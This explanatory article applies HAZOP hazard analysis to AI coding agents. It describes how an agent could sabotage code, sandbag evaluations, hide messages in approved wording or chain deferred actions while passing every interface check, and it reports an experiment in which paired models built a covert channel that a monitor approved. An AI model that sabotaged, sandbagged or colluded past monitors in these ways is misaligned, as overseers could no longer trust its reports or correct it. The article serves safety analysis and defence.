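# Hazards that appear nominal at every interface of an AI agent

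## How is an AI agent examined for hazards at its interfaces?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools and reading the results. It affects the world only through interfaces, which are points where something observable goes in or out, such as a tool call, a message, a stored file or a final report. Engineers can examine each interface in turn and ask how what passes through it might differ from what they intended, roughly as chemical engineers have examined pipes and pumps since the 1960s. But some hazards (system states that can lead to harm) begin inside the model and leave every interface looking as it should. For example, an agent might plant a fault in code that still passes all its tests. AI safety researchers have not settled how far interface-by-interface analysis can deal with such hazards, or what a developer may claim about safety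 if it cannot.

Chemical engineers use a method called the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team divides a design into small sections and works through a list of prompt words for each, looking for ways the section could stop doing what its designers intended.

### The HAZOP procedure

HAZOP comes from Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British chemical company. The Society of Chemical Industry's article *Safety first* (2016) describes how three people met three days a week for four months in the early 1960s to go through the design of a new phenol plant. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, dates that study to 1964 and the first use of the full method to 1968. By then, ICI had abandoned a vinyl acetate plant within six months of starting it up. The company also distrusted its existing design reviews because their quality depended too heavily on who was on the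 team, according to *HAZOP*, a UK Ministry of Defence guidance page on ASEMS Online. Courses for outsiders began in 1974, shortly after the Flixborough disaster killed 28 people at a British chemical plant, and the first one was fully booked.

The rules are now in IEC 61882, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001) is the British printing of the first edition. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) replaced that edition, mostly to tidy the terminology and improve a case study. Both editions use "part" for what most practitioners call a node.

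The standard's introductory example illustrates the procedure well. Separate pumps feed materials A and B from two tanks into a reactor. The reactor could explode if A is not always in excess of B.

1. The team divides the design into nodes, each small enough that someone can state what it is for. One node here is the line from tank A to the reactor, including its pump.
2. It writes down the design intent of the node, which IEC defines as the "desired, or specified range of behaviour" of the node's properties. For this line the intent is to move A continuously from the tank to the reactor, faster than B arrives. The properties are the material, the activity, the source and the destination.
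3. It combines each guideword with each property. NO and "material A" gives "no material A". Some pairs make no sense, and the team drops them.
4. For each credible deviation it looks backwards for causes and forwards for consequences. Tank A may be empty, in which case B flows alone and the reactor may explode.
5. It notes any safeguards. The drawing shows none.
6. It records an action and names someone to follow it up: consider a low-level alarm on tank A, with a trip that stops pump B. Then it moves to the next pair.

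The team usually has four to seven members, including the designer, a user, and a study leader from outside the design team. They need an accurate drawing because a HAZOP covers only what appears on the drawing.

Guidewords are deliberately vague because they are meant to prompt ideas. The team has to decide beforehand what each one means for the system it is examining. BSI gives interpretations for a process plant and for a programmable electronic system, which is more like an AI agent.

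| Guideword | In a process plant | In a programmable electronic system |
|---|---|---|
| NO | No flow | No data or control signal passes |
| MORE / LESS | Higher or lower temperature | Data passes faster or slower than intended |
| AS WELL AS | Impurities are present | An extra or spurious signal is present |
| PART OF | Only some of the fluid transfers | The signal is incomplete |
| REVERSE | Fluid flows backwards | Normally not relevant |
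| OTHER THAN | The wrong material transfers | The signal is incorrect |
| EARLY / LATE | Cooling happens at the wrong clock time | The signal arrives at the wrong clock time |
| BEFORE / AFTER | Mixing happens out of sequence | The signal arrives out of sequence |

The method also works on systems without pipes. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, applied guidewords to software-style diagrams of a robot that helps frail patients stand up. The properties were conditions that should hold before, during or after the movement, such as "the robot is in front of the patient". Applying the guideword NO to that condition gives a case where the robot is out of position when the patient tries to stand, so the patient may fall. Since $g$ guidewords and $p$ properties make $g \times p$ combinations, the six guidewords and nine conditions for standing up already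 give 54 possible deviations.

### Agent, scaffold and tool-call graph

A language model takes in text and puts out text. It becomes an agent when someone wraps it in a scaffold, the ordinary software that passes it inputs, runs its tool calls and stores its memory. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes a loop that starts with an event, such as a user's message or a scheduled trigger like a cron job (a command that the operating system runs at set times). The scaffold adds the chat history, long-term memory and descriptions of the available tools as context. The model returns a structured response, and the scaffold extracts the tool calls, runs them, appends the results to the list of messages, and sends the list back to the model. Even a small job takes several steps. In an example from *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), an agent updates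 a file by calling a tool to read it, generating the new content, and calling another tool to write it.

A hazard analyst can use the list of agent actions in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), which classifies every action as a tool call, a message to a person or another agent, or a text output. Only tool calls directly change the state of the world. If the agent takes tool action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the next state follows the distribution $T(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$. The agent also carries an explicit memory $m_t$ from step to step. The actions and memory all pass through the scaffold, which can therefore log them. The full ordered log of one run is its trace. The trace includes what the model computes between reading its context and writing its response only to the extent that the model writes it out.

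The examiner draws a tool-call graph, with a box for the model and for each tool, memory store and other agent, and an arrow wherever one of them can pass data or a command to another. The graph includes possible transfers that may not appear in a trace, which records only what was passed.

Its boxes and arrows are well suited to being HAZOP nodes. A box is an activity, and an arrow is a transfer from a source to a destination, just like the line from tank A. Someone can write down the purpose of each, and the scaffold can monitor what goes in and out. The IEC standard also allows this reading, since it lists individual signals and steps in a procedure as possible nodes. For computer-based systems, it names communication, interfaces and data processing as the likely characteristics of nodes.

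*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness in AI and AI safety, contains a looser version of this exercise, with a general diagram of an agent and risks identified for specific components. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes HAZOP in a long list of candidate strategies. A worked HAZOP of a language-model agent is harder to find, so the one below is an illustration that follows the standard's pattern.

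### A coding agent with five interfaces

Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its invoicing software. An engineer writes a ticket, the agent changes the code, and a second agent reviews the change. The first agent can keep notes between tasks and schedule jobs to run later. It sends the engineer a report at the end of each task.

| Interface | Design intent | Interface check |
|---|---|---|
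| Task instructions in | One ticket from an approved engineer, asking for one change | Sender is on the approved list; all fields of the ticket are full |
| Repository edits | Changes to the code that the ticket calls for, with tests | Lists of permitted files, test suite, size limit |
| Messages to the second agent | A plain explanation of the change | Filter for passwords, customer data and unreadable text |
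| Memory and scheduled jobs | Notes that help with later tasks; jobs that rerun tests | List of permitted job types; scan of the notes for passwords |
| Final report | A true account of what the agent changed and tested | Comparison of the report with the log |

An interface check tests what passes through one interface and returns either "as intended" or "deviation". The three middle rows correspond to memory, tool execution and communication between agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also separates these components, because each raises its own security concerns.

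At the second interface, repository edits, the agent might receive a ticket to round invoice totals to the nearest cent instead of rounding down. The team writes in the design intent for this node that the agent should change the rounding in the totals file and touch no other code except the matching test file. The agent should also add or update a test for every function it changes and delete at most 50 lines. It should put the change on a separate branch (a working copy of the code) and merge it into the main version only after review.

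The properties are then the files, the tests, the amount of deletion, the behaviour of the code, the branch and the order of steps. A worksheet might contain these rows:

| Guideword and property | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTHER THAN, files | The agent edits a file with a similar name | Two folders each contain a totals file | Invoices stay wrong; something else changes | List of permitted files |
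| AS WELL AS, files | The agent also edits the tax settings | It tries to make a failing test pass | Wrong tax on every invoice | List of permitted files |
| NO, tests | No test covers the changed function | The agent stops once the old tests pass | A later fault goes unnoticed | Script that requires a test for each changed line |
| MORE, deletion | The agent removes 600 lines | It rewrites the whole file instead of one function | Working code disappears | 50-line limit |
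| PART OF, behaviour | Invoices round correctly, refunds do not | Refunds use their own copy of the function | Refunds do not match invoices | None |
| REVERSE, behaviour | The edit undoes last month's bug fix | The agent starts from an old copy | The bug returns | Test written for that fix |
| OTHER THAN, branch | The edit goes straight to the main version | Wrong setting in the scaffold | Unreviewed code reaches customers | Repository refuses the edit |
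| BEFORE, order | The merge comes before the review | The agent takes "tests passed" for approval | Unreviewed code reaches customers | Repository refuses the merge |

BSI marks the guideword REVERSE as normally irrelevant for programmable systems, but a code repository keeps its own history, so an edit can run backwards. Teams do better to rethink the guidewords for their own system than to copy the standard's interpretations. The HAZOP also exposes a missing safeguard in the PART OF row. Someone in the meeting remembers that refunds have their own rounding code, and the recorder writes an action to add a test that compares a refund with its invoice.

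Each check in the table takes information from the edit or runs the code, then compares the result with something a person wrote down in advance. These checks are crude but often adequate. A limit of 50 deleted lines will reliably stop the accidental 600-line deletion, though it will sometimes also block a good clean-up until one engineer approves it.

### Identifying a hazard and detecting it

Filling in the worksheet is one activity and running the checks is another. People confuse them easily, since both are about deviations.

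Analysts identify hazards before the agent is used, while checks at its interfaces detect them during use. For example, analysts might record that the agent could edit the wrong file. During use, a script can detect such an edit by comparing the file path with a list, and then reject it.

A check can catch a hazard that the team never identified. For example, the script will reject an edit to the payroll code even if nobody in the meeting thought of payroll. The team can also identify a hazard that nobody knows how to check for. BSI tells the team to record every hazard on the worksheet, whatever alarms or protections already exist. By the same reasoning, the worksheet should include hazards that no instrument can detect.

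The calendar agent in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both activities. It has tools to list events, change an event, and send an email. A user books a treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends the colleagues an email that reveals the appointment. No attacker is involved, and each tool works as intended.

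Doshi and colleagues identify this hazard on paper using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control actions in a model of who controls what, where HAZOP would use guidewords. They list the people affected, what each of them values and what each could lose, and derive a requirement that notification emails leave out private information unless the user has authorised it. They then turn the requirement into a rule that no call to the email tool may contain data that is private to someone other than the recipient. To test the rule, they build a formal model in Alloy, a language whose analysis tool searches every possible run up to a fixed length. The search soon finds a run in which private data reaches an outside email when the model has no rules, but finds none once the rules are added.

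The researchers had identified hazards and designed a way to detect them, but they had not yet run an agent. They left the software for intercepting live tool calls to future work. That software would also need accurate labels for which data are private, and the formal result holds only for the tools in the model. Still, it was right to do the analysis first, because the researchers learned from it what a check at the email tool would have to look for.

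### Hazards that are nominal at every interface

Anything that passes an interface is nominal if it lies within the stated intent for that interface, so the check there raises no deviation. Nobody at the invoicing company wants sabotaged code, but a check can only compare an edit with the intent that someone managed to write down.

Write the trace of a run as $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$, let $i(k)$ be the interface that item $x_k$ passed, and let $c_{i(k)}$ be the check at that interface. The run is nominal at every interface if

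$$c_{i(k)}(x_k) = \text{``as intended''} \quad \text{for every } k = 1, \dots, n.$$

A hazard is nominal at every interface if it can be present in such a run. The definition does not refer to harm. Such hazards pass the checks partly because each check examines a single item.

Four main kinds of hazard appear nominal at every interface. In steganography, the coding agent's message to the reviewing agent reads as an ordinary explanation of the change, but its wording carries information that only the intended reader can recover. In sandbagging, the agent deliberately performs below its ability, typically in an evaluation, and then truthfully reports the low score. In sabotage, the agent writes code that appears to meet its specification and passes the tests but fails or causes harm in circumstances that no test covers. In a deferred action, the agent saves a harmless-looking note one day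 and schedules a permitted job the next, and together these prepare a harmful step that comes weeks later.

The worksheet entry "The agent edits the wrong file" names a departure that anyone can see in the edit. A sabotaged edit shows no such departure, because the file and branch are correct, the tests are there, the deletion is small and the review came first.

This becomes a practical problem when a developer has to justify using the agent. The usual way to do this is with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The invoicing company's main claim might be that its agent can maintain the billing code without serious loss to the company or its customers. To support this, the company would argue that its safeguards control the hazards on the worksheet, using test results and logs as evidence. It would also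 need to argue that the team has identified all relevant hazards, which is called the completeness claim.

A HAZOP can support a completeness claim up to a point. If the team records every combination it considered, including those that revealed no problem, an auditor can see how thorough the search was. A worksheet that lists only the problems found doesn't show this. BSI points out that the search is comprehensive only if the properties cover every relevant aspect of the design intent and the guidewords cover every deviation, and that no method of this type can guarantee to find everything. If the invoicing agent now completes a thousand tickets without an alarm, the company learns something about wrong files and oversized deletions, but nothing about a hazard that would not show in the traces.

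## Why can a hazard pass every interface check?

An engineer who sees a run without alarms will be tempted to conclude that the run was free of hazards. Take the trace $x_1, \dots, x_n$ again, with $c_{i(k)}$ as the check that judges item $x_k$. The inference is then

$$c_{i(k)}(x_k) = \text{``as intended''} \ \text{ for every } k \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \text{the run contains no hazard.}$$

Passing every interface check rules out a hazard if two conditions hold. First, the hazard must be a fact about a single item that crosses an interface, so that anyone who fully understood the item would find the hazard in it. Second, the check at that interface must flag every such item. An edit to the wrong file meets both conditions because the file path shows the mistake.

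Deferred actions, hidden messages and sandbagging all fail the first condition, but for different reasons. Sabotaged code usually meets the first condition but fails the second. Deferred actions are the easiest to fix, so they come first.

### Deferred actions and checks with memory

Suppose the invoicing agent saves a note on Monday containing the command that clears the test database. On Tuesday it schedules a monthly job that runs whatever command is in the note and then reruns the tests. Two weeks later it edits the note so that the command names the live database. Neither version of the note contains a password, and the job type is on the permitted list, so every check passes. At the end of the month the job deletes the company's invoices.

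The edited note and the job that reads it are harmful only in combination, which makes the hazard a property of the whole trace. The trace contains everything needed to see the hazard, so a check that keeps a record of earlier items could catch it.

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what checks of this sort can enforce. His "execution monitor" watches the steps of one run as they happen and stops the run if the next step would break the policy. Firewalls and the security kernels of operating systems are examples. He describes such a monitor as an automaton, which has a set of states and rules for moving between them. One of his automata forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file:

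1. The automaton starts in the state "no file read", where it allows everything.
2. When the program reads a file, the automaton moves to the state "file read".
3. In that state it has no rule for a send, so if the program tries to send a message, the monitor stops it.

Reading a file and sending a message are each allowed, but sending a message after reading a file is forbidden. The same design would protect the invoices, because once a job reads a note, the monitor would move to a state that blocks edits to that note.

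Schneider proved that a monitor like this can enforce a policy only if the policy is what computer scientists call a safety property, meaning roughly that some specific bad thing never happens. In his notation, a policy $P$ on the set $\Pi$ of all runs of a system must have the form

$$P(\Pi): \ \forall \sigma \in \Pi, \ \hat{P}(\sigma),$$

where $\hat{P}$ judges one run $\sigma$ without looking at any other. A run that breaks the policy must also break it after finitely many steps, and no later step may repair the damage. "Every customer who pays gets served" fails this test, because a seller who hasn't delivered yet might still deliver tomorrow. History-based access control, where permission depends on what happened earlier, passes it, as Basin et al. (2012) note.

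There is some evidence that a guard with memory works for language-model agents. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a calendar task in which each disclosure was permitted but the total could exceed what the user had consented to. Without a guard, the agent (the open-weights model Qwen3-30B) exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it still did so in 20 of 60. With a guard that added up the disclosures and refused any that would exceed the limit, it did so in none, and that guard blocked none of 120 harmless runs. The study used one synthetic task, and a second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

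The guard worked because someone had written down the limit, but nobody at the invoicing company has written a rule about notes that jobs read. Schneider also warns that a rule against sending covers only the ways to send that it lists, and some ways may lie "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The monitor also has to keep its records for as long as the agent's notes last. If the scaffold starts a fresh monitor with each ticket, the monitor will have no record of Monday's note when the agent edits it.

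### Hidden messages and comparisons between runs

Even a check with a complete record of one run cannot, in general, detect a hidden message. Suppose the reviewing agent belongs to an outside contractor that wants to know whether the company plans to drop it. The invoicing agent has seen the answer, a secret bit $h$ that is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each message it sends must be one of two approved phrases, "The change is ready" ($A$) or "This change is ready" ($B$).

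A leaking sender uses $A$ when $h = 0$ and $B$ when $h = 1$. An innocent sender flips a coin. Writing each run as a pair of secret and phrase, the two senders can produce these sets of runs:

$$T_{\text{leak}} = \{(0,A),\ (1,B)\}, \qquad T_{\text{coin}} = \{(0,A),\ (0,B),\ (1,A),\ (1,B)\}.$$

Every run of the leaking sender is also a possible run of the innocent one, so a check that never raises an alarm on the innocent sender must accept everything the leaking sender does. This holds however sophisticated the check is, even if it is given $h$. Information leaked because a different secret would have produced a different phrase, and a single run contains only the phrase produced for the actual secret.

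Clarkson and Schneider (2009) developed the theory behind this in *Hyperproperties*. A trace property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if all of the system's traces are in the set. Removing some of a system's possible traces can therefore never break a trace property. But it can break secrecy, as happens in going from $T_{\text{coin}}$ to $T_{\text{leak}}$, so secrecy is not a trace property. It is a hyperproperty, which is a set of sets of traces and so a condition on the system as a whole. A limit on average response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, since one slow run doesn't show whether the average is acceptable.

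The classic secrecy condition is noninterference, which they take from the computer scientists Goguen and Meseguer. It requires that what privileged users do has no effect on what ordinary users observe. A version for systems that make random choices is

$$\forall t_1, t_2 \in T \ \ \exists t_3 \in T: \quad \text{secret}(t_3) = \text{secret}(t_1) \ \text{ and } \ \text{public}(t_3) = \text{public}(t_2).$$

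This condition means that any secret can occur with any public behaviour. The innocent sender satisfies it, but the leaking sender does not. With $t_1 = (0,A)$ and $t_2 = (1,B)$, the condition requires the run $(0,B)$, which the leaking sender never produces.

An auditor who compares runs can do better than one who doesn't, but may still be unable to reach a verdict. If the auditor has seen only $(0,A)$ and $(1,B)$, the missing run might turn up next time. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) points out that for some conditions that require particular runs to exist, no finite set of observations justifies a verdict. But if an agent makes no random choices, two runs with the same public inputs, different secrets and different messages prove a leak. Clarkson and Schneider use the term 2-safety for a condition that two finite traces can refute, and show that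 checking it amounts to running two copies of the system side by side and monitoring the pair.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so auditors have to use statistics. Suppose a sender matches the phrase to the secret 60% of the time instead of always. In 100 runs, an unbiased sender will match about 50 times by chance, give or take 5, and the biased one about 60 times. So even an auditor who knows the secret and the code needs around a hundred runs to become suspicious. In practice the auditor knows neither, and has to test many possible secrets against many features of the wording.

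Pandey and colleagues prove a general version of the two-sender argument. Their policy requires that an agent's disclosures depend only on information its purpose authorises it to use. A violation is a difference between two runs, so no single run can violate the policy on its own. A monitor that checks runs one at a time and raises no false alarms must therefore accept every run, so it cannot detect violations.

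In the researchers' example, a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. If the user is busy with an ordinary meeting, the assistant offers slot 10. If the user is busy with a confidential interview, it offers slot 11, although the same slots are free in both cases. Nine language models judged these runs one action at a time, in ten scenarios with three repetitions each. Eight of them never blocked an action. The ninth blocked something in 3 of 30 cases, and in 1 of 30 harmless control cases. When the researchers showed the same models both runs together, eight flagged the problem all 30 times and the other flagged it 17 times.

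Showing a judge the two runs side by side reveals much of the answer, and a monitor in real use would have to create the second run itself by repeating the task with a different secret. Still, the experiment fits the theorem well, since the same models went from missing the hazard to detecting it almost perfectly when the researchers gave them a second run. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about monitors that read transcripts. What they can detect depends on how far the distributions of runs differ, which parts of a run they see and how often they can replay it, and making the monitor more capable does not help.

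This doesn't show that agents actually leak in this way. Pandey and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 80 scheduling runs and found no leak. Their first analysis had reported a significant leak, but only because the software counted an irrelevant word.

### Sandbagging and the ability nobody observes

Suppose the company gives a new agent an exam of 100 programming tasks before deciding how much access it should have. The agent solves 40 and reports that it solved 40, and the log confirms this. Whether there is a hazard depends on how many tasks the agent could have solved. The exam measured its ability correctly if 40 was the most it could solve, but if it could have solved 90, the company is about to put weak safeguards around a strong agent.

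Let $s$ be the score and $a$ the score the agent would get if it tried its best. Luck aside, $s \le a$, and the hazard lies in the gap $a - s$. The trace shows $s$ but not $a$. By definition, Schneider's monitors cannot use this kind of knowledge, because watching the steps of a run does not reveal "alternative possible executions".

An auditor can look for hidden messages by comparing runs, but this may not expose an agent that holds back in exams. An agent that holds back in every exam can produce exactly the same set of exam traces as a weak agent. A hyperproperty depends only on the set of traces, so no hyperproperty of the exam can then distinguish the two agents. The strong agent would reveal itself only by doing well elsewhere, for example in later work where it has no reason to hold back, and by then the company would already have used the score.

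Clarkson and Schneider touch on the same asymmetry when they discuss an observer who can restart a system as often as they like but cannot look inside it. The observer sees the choices the system makes but can never see that it is incapable of making a different one. One success proves that the system has an ability, but it can fail any number of times and still have that ability. The company can therefore treat a high score as good evidence of ability, but a low score is evidence of inability only to the extent that the company has reason to think the agent tried. Changing the exam conditions or examining the model's internal computations may provide such reasons.

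Sandbagging also has to be deliberate, and the trace doesn't show intent either. A model that misread the answer format may leave the same trace as one that failed on purpose.

### Sabotaged code and what the specification leaves out

A sabotaged edit is different because the fault is in the item that passed the check. The agent's task in the company's ticket was to round invoice totals to the nearest cent. \$10.005 is equally close to \$10.00 and \$10.01, and the ticket has no rule for ties. An agent could write code that rounds ties down for one favoured customer and up for everyone else. This code would meet the written specification. Everybody at the company would object to it, but nobody had thought to write down that customers should get the same treatment.

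A check can miss a hazard because the written specification omits part of what its writers meant, or because nobody can test everything it requires. If the program stores a total as a 64-bit number, a million tests cover about one possible value in 18 trillion. That is usually enough to catch honest mistakes, since a programmer who gets rounding wrong tends to get it wrong for many values at once. But a saboteur can put the fault at one value that no test uses.

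The company could not replace its tests with a program that reads any possible edit and decides with certainty whether it will ever misbehave. Suppose a program $D$ could always determine correctly whether another program will ever make a forbidden bank transfer. For any program $M$ and input $w$, write a new program that first runs $M$ on $w$ and then, if $M$ finishes, makes the transfer. The new program makes the transfer exactly when $M$ finishes, so we could use $D$ to determine whether any program finishes on any input. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so $D$ cannot exist.

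Rice's theorem generalises the result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that the theorem does not cover structural properties, such as whether a machine's description has at most 100 states. The interface checks on the invoicing agent's edits rely heavily on structural properties. A script can always decide whether an edit deletes more than 50 lines, but the company cares about that limit mostly as a clue to what the code will do.

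Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who must decide whether to run programs written by an AI assistant, using only evidence that a machine can check in finite time. If a program ever performs a forbidden action, anyone who watches it for long enough will see this, but no such evidence can clear every safe program. One example searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled since 1742. It passes every test of up to a million steps. When the requirement is confidentiality, the gatekeeper cannot count on confirming either a violation or its absence.

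In practice, these theorems are a much smaller obstacle for the company than the two more ordinary gaps. A saboteur can exploit a ticket that doesn't mention ties without relying on Goldbach's conjecture. Even a perfect verifier would not help with the favoured customer, because it would correctly confirm that the code does what the ticket asks.

### Must all harm pass through an interface?

Defenders of interface analysis can fairly reply that an agent can't delete a database or mislead an engineer merely by computing something. It has to call a tool, send a message, save a file or write a report. If the company lists every interface and puts a check on each one, the agent can't affect the world without passing a check.

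Computer security has relied on this idea for decades under the name of complete mediation, which means that every relevant action goes through the monitor. Schneider cites an earlier argument by John Rushby for using the same kind of small, trusted core in safety-critical systems. The argument also has a simple mathematical form. Let $w$ be the state of the world at the start of a run. The effects of the run are then

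$$\text{effects} = F(w, x_1, \dots, x_n),$$

for some function $F$. The model's internal state does not appear. Two agents that put out the same items at the same times, in the same world, do the same harm, whatever was going on inside them.

The premise that harm must pass an interface is right if the list of interfaces is complete, including channels that nobody designed as channels, such as how long the agent takes to reply. But the harm need not appear there as a recognisable deviation. The function $F$ exists, but the checks can't compute it because they lack facts about $w$, such as what the contractor will do with the phrase "This change is ready" or how the company will use a score of 40. The sandbagged score appears in the final report as a true number, and the harm comes when somebody relies on it.

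Adding more checks of the same kind doesn't close the gap. Schneider showed that several monitors running together enforce the conjunction of their separate policies. This lets engineers build a complicated policy out of simple ones, but it also means that a check at every interface enforces only the combination of the individual policies.

The defence is more successful if the company uses its control of the interfaces to restrict the agent instead of trying to recognise bad items. If each message must be one of $m$ phrases and the agent sends $n$ messages, then the choice of phrases can carry at most

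$$n \log_2 m \ \text{bits}.$$

An agent that chooses between two phrases for each of 20 messages can send 20 bits, enough to pass on a six-digit passcode. If only one phrase is allowed, its choice of phrase conveys nothing. If the scaffold also fixes the number and timing of the messages, the agent cannot leak the secret through them even if it tries, and nobody has to detect an attempt. Schneider says in a footnote that all monitors said to prevent information flow work this way. They enforce a stricter policy that implies secrecy, which also forbids some harmless behaviour.

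### What the impossibility results leave open

Impossibility theorems rule out only checks that meet specific demands. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that is right about every program, and the theorem of Pandey and colleagues rules out a monitor that looks at single runs, never raises a false alarm and still detects something. A company that gives up one of these demands can often get a useful check.

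It could accept false alarms. A check that always flags phrase $B$ would catch the leaking sender whenever $h = 1$, but it would also flag half of the innocent sender's messages. Alternatively, the gatekeeper may refuse programs that it cannot judge. Pérez-Acle writes $P$ for the set of permitted programs and $O$ for those that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. It is enough to have a checkable set $A$ with

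$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P.$$

Some systems in everyday use work this way. The verifier for eBPF, a technology for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, admits only programs it can prove safe. With proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a program must also supply a proof that a machine can check.

The share of safe machines that a gatekeeper rejects depends on what it must guarantee. Pérez-Acle measured this on every possible machine of a very simple kind. A rule that admits only machines without any forbidden action admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For confidentiality, the share admitted by a rule that accepts only machines that publish nothing fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. These rules were about the crudest available, and cleverer ones should admit more safe machines.

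A time limit makes every question of this sort decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program in a sandbox for the full time and see what happens. No checker that is always right can be much faster than this. Pérez-Acle proves this with a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of the verdict. He built such programs against eight checkers, and only the one that used the full time was right.

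Programs like that are rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Among 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught all of the unsafe ones. An 8-step test missed up to 30% of them, depending on program length. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". This is reassuring about accidents but much less so about sabotage, since a saboteur may well know how long the tests run.

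Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, draw a more ambitious lesson. They apply Rice's theorem to AI models themselves and argue that developers should build the guarantee into the architecture, including a guarantee that the model always stops, instead of trying to verify an arbitrary model afterwards. Real models run on finite machines, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. This is little help with verification, because a machine with $m$ bits of memory has $2^m$ possible states. Restricting the system in advance is still good advice, and a company can follow it without redesigning the model:

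| Hazard | A restriction that removes or limits it | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred action | Erase the agent's notes after each ticket and allow no scheduled jobs | The agent repeats work and forgets useful lessons |
| Hidden message | One fixed phrase, sent at a fixed time | The reviewer gets no explanation of the change |
| Sabotaged code | Accept only changes to a table of rounding rules, which an engineer reads in full | The agent cannot do most of the tickets |
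| Sandbagging | Apply the same safeguards whatever the score | A low score no longer earns lighter safeguards |

The restriction in the last row applies to the company. There is nothing to restrict at the interface, because the harm comes from a number the company asked for.

Pérez-Acle also advises people who write requirements to ask for something that the program visibly does, because a finite record can confirm that it happened but cannot confirm that a program will never do something. The invoicing company can confirm that a named engineer approved a particular edit before the merge, but no log can confirm that its agent will never write harmful code.

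## Can messages that pass inspection carry hidden information?

An agent that chooses between two approved phrases can in principle leak a secret past any check that reads one message at a time. In the invoicing example, someone had to decide beforehand what each phrase meant. Some recent models can skip this step because they develop private meanings for ordinary sentences while working on a task together.

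### Two agents and four possible secrets

Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, put pairs of agents into a simulated security incident. The sender works for a security firm and the receiver works for its customer. One of four network connections is malicious. Only the sender knows which, and the researchers told it to keep this confidential. Each round goes as follows:

1. A program picks the malicious connection at random and tells the sender.
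2. The sender writes a summary of a public report on the incident, 12 to 20 words long.
3. A monitor sees only the report and the summary. It blocks the summary if it makes unsupported claims or seems to disclose anything, even in code.
4. The receiver reads the summary and chooses a connection to block.
5. Both agents learn whether the receiver chose correctly, and the team scores a point if it did.

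The public report is the same in every round, so an honest summary gives the receiver no clue, and the receiver should be right 25% of the time. Nobody gives the agents a code, and the models' parameters stay fixed, so the agents can learn only from the record of earlier rounds that each keeps in its context. The main feedback in that record is one bit per round, showing whether the receiver was right.

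The researchers ran ten games of 60 rounds with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in both roles. Accuracy rose from chance to 98.8% (158 of 160 decisions) in the final test. The monitor, also Sol, approved every final summary.

The researchers then gave the same approved summaries to a receiver with an empty history. It used the same model and instructions, but its accuracy was 26.2%, no better than guessing. To recover the secret, a reader therefore needs both the message and a record of how this sender's wording matched the right answers in earlier rounds. The monitor had no such record, so it was in much the same position as this receiver.

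Two further tests confirm that the receiver relied on the wording. When the researchers replaced each summary with a standard reply, accuracy fell to 27.5%. When they swapped in a summary the sender had written for a different connection, the receiver chose that connection in all 160 cases.

Most of the summaries were also honest. The researchers reviewed 320 final summaries from Sol and a sister model, Terra, and found 228 that added nothing to the report and contained no recognisable code. The receiver got 220 of these right with its history and 63 without it.

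The receiver reached 95.6% accuracy using only the latest eight rounds. This suggests giving the monitor the same record of messages and outcomes. Dineen and colleagues did not test such a monitor, and a company may not have the record if someone else owns the receiver.

### Weaker senders and an easy game

Not every model managed this. The researchers tried five senders, always with Sol as receiver and monitor.

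| Sender | Accuracy with history | Accuracy with empty history | Final messages delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 26.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 26.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 20.6% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 30.6% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 30.0% | 80.0% |

Most of Luna's messages passed the checks, but the receiver learned nothing from them. Sonnet's score is below chance because the checks rejected 90% of its final messages and each rejection counted as a failure. Opus's average combines three games in which it established a channel with seven in which it failed. In one of the three successful games, the receiver identified 13 of 16 secrets even with an empty history. The secret was readable from the message alone, but the monitor did not detect it.

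The game made leaking unusually easy. The team scored points for doing what the sender's instructions forbade, and the agents had 60 rounds to practise on the same four secrets. The sender also saw which connection the receiver had chosen, which gave it more than one bit of feedback. In an earlier version with a different report, monitor and form of feedback, the agents succeeded in only 2 of 20 games.

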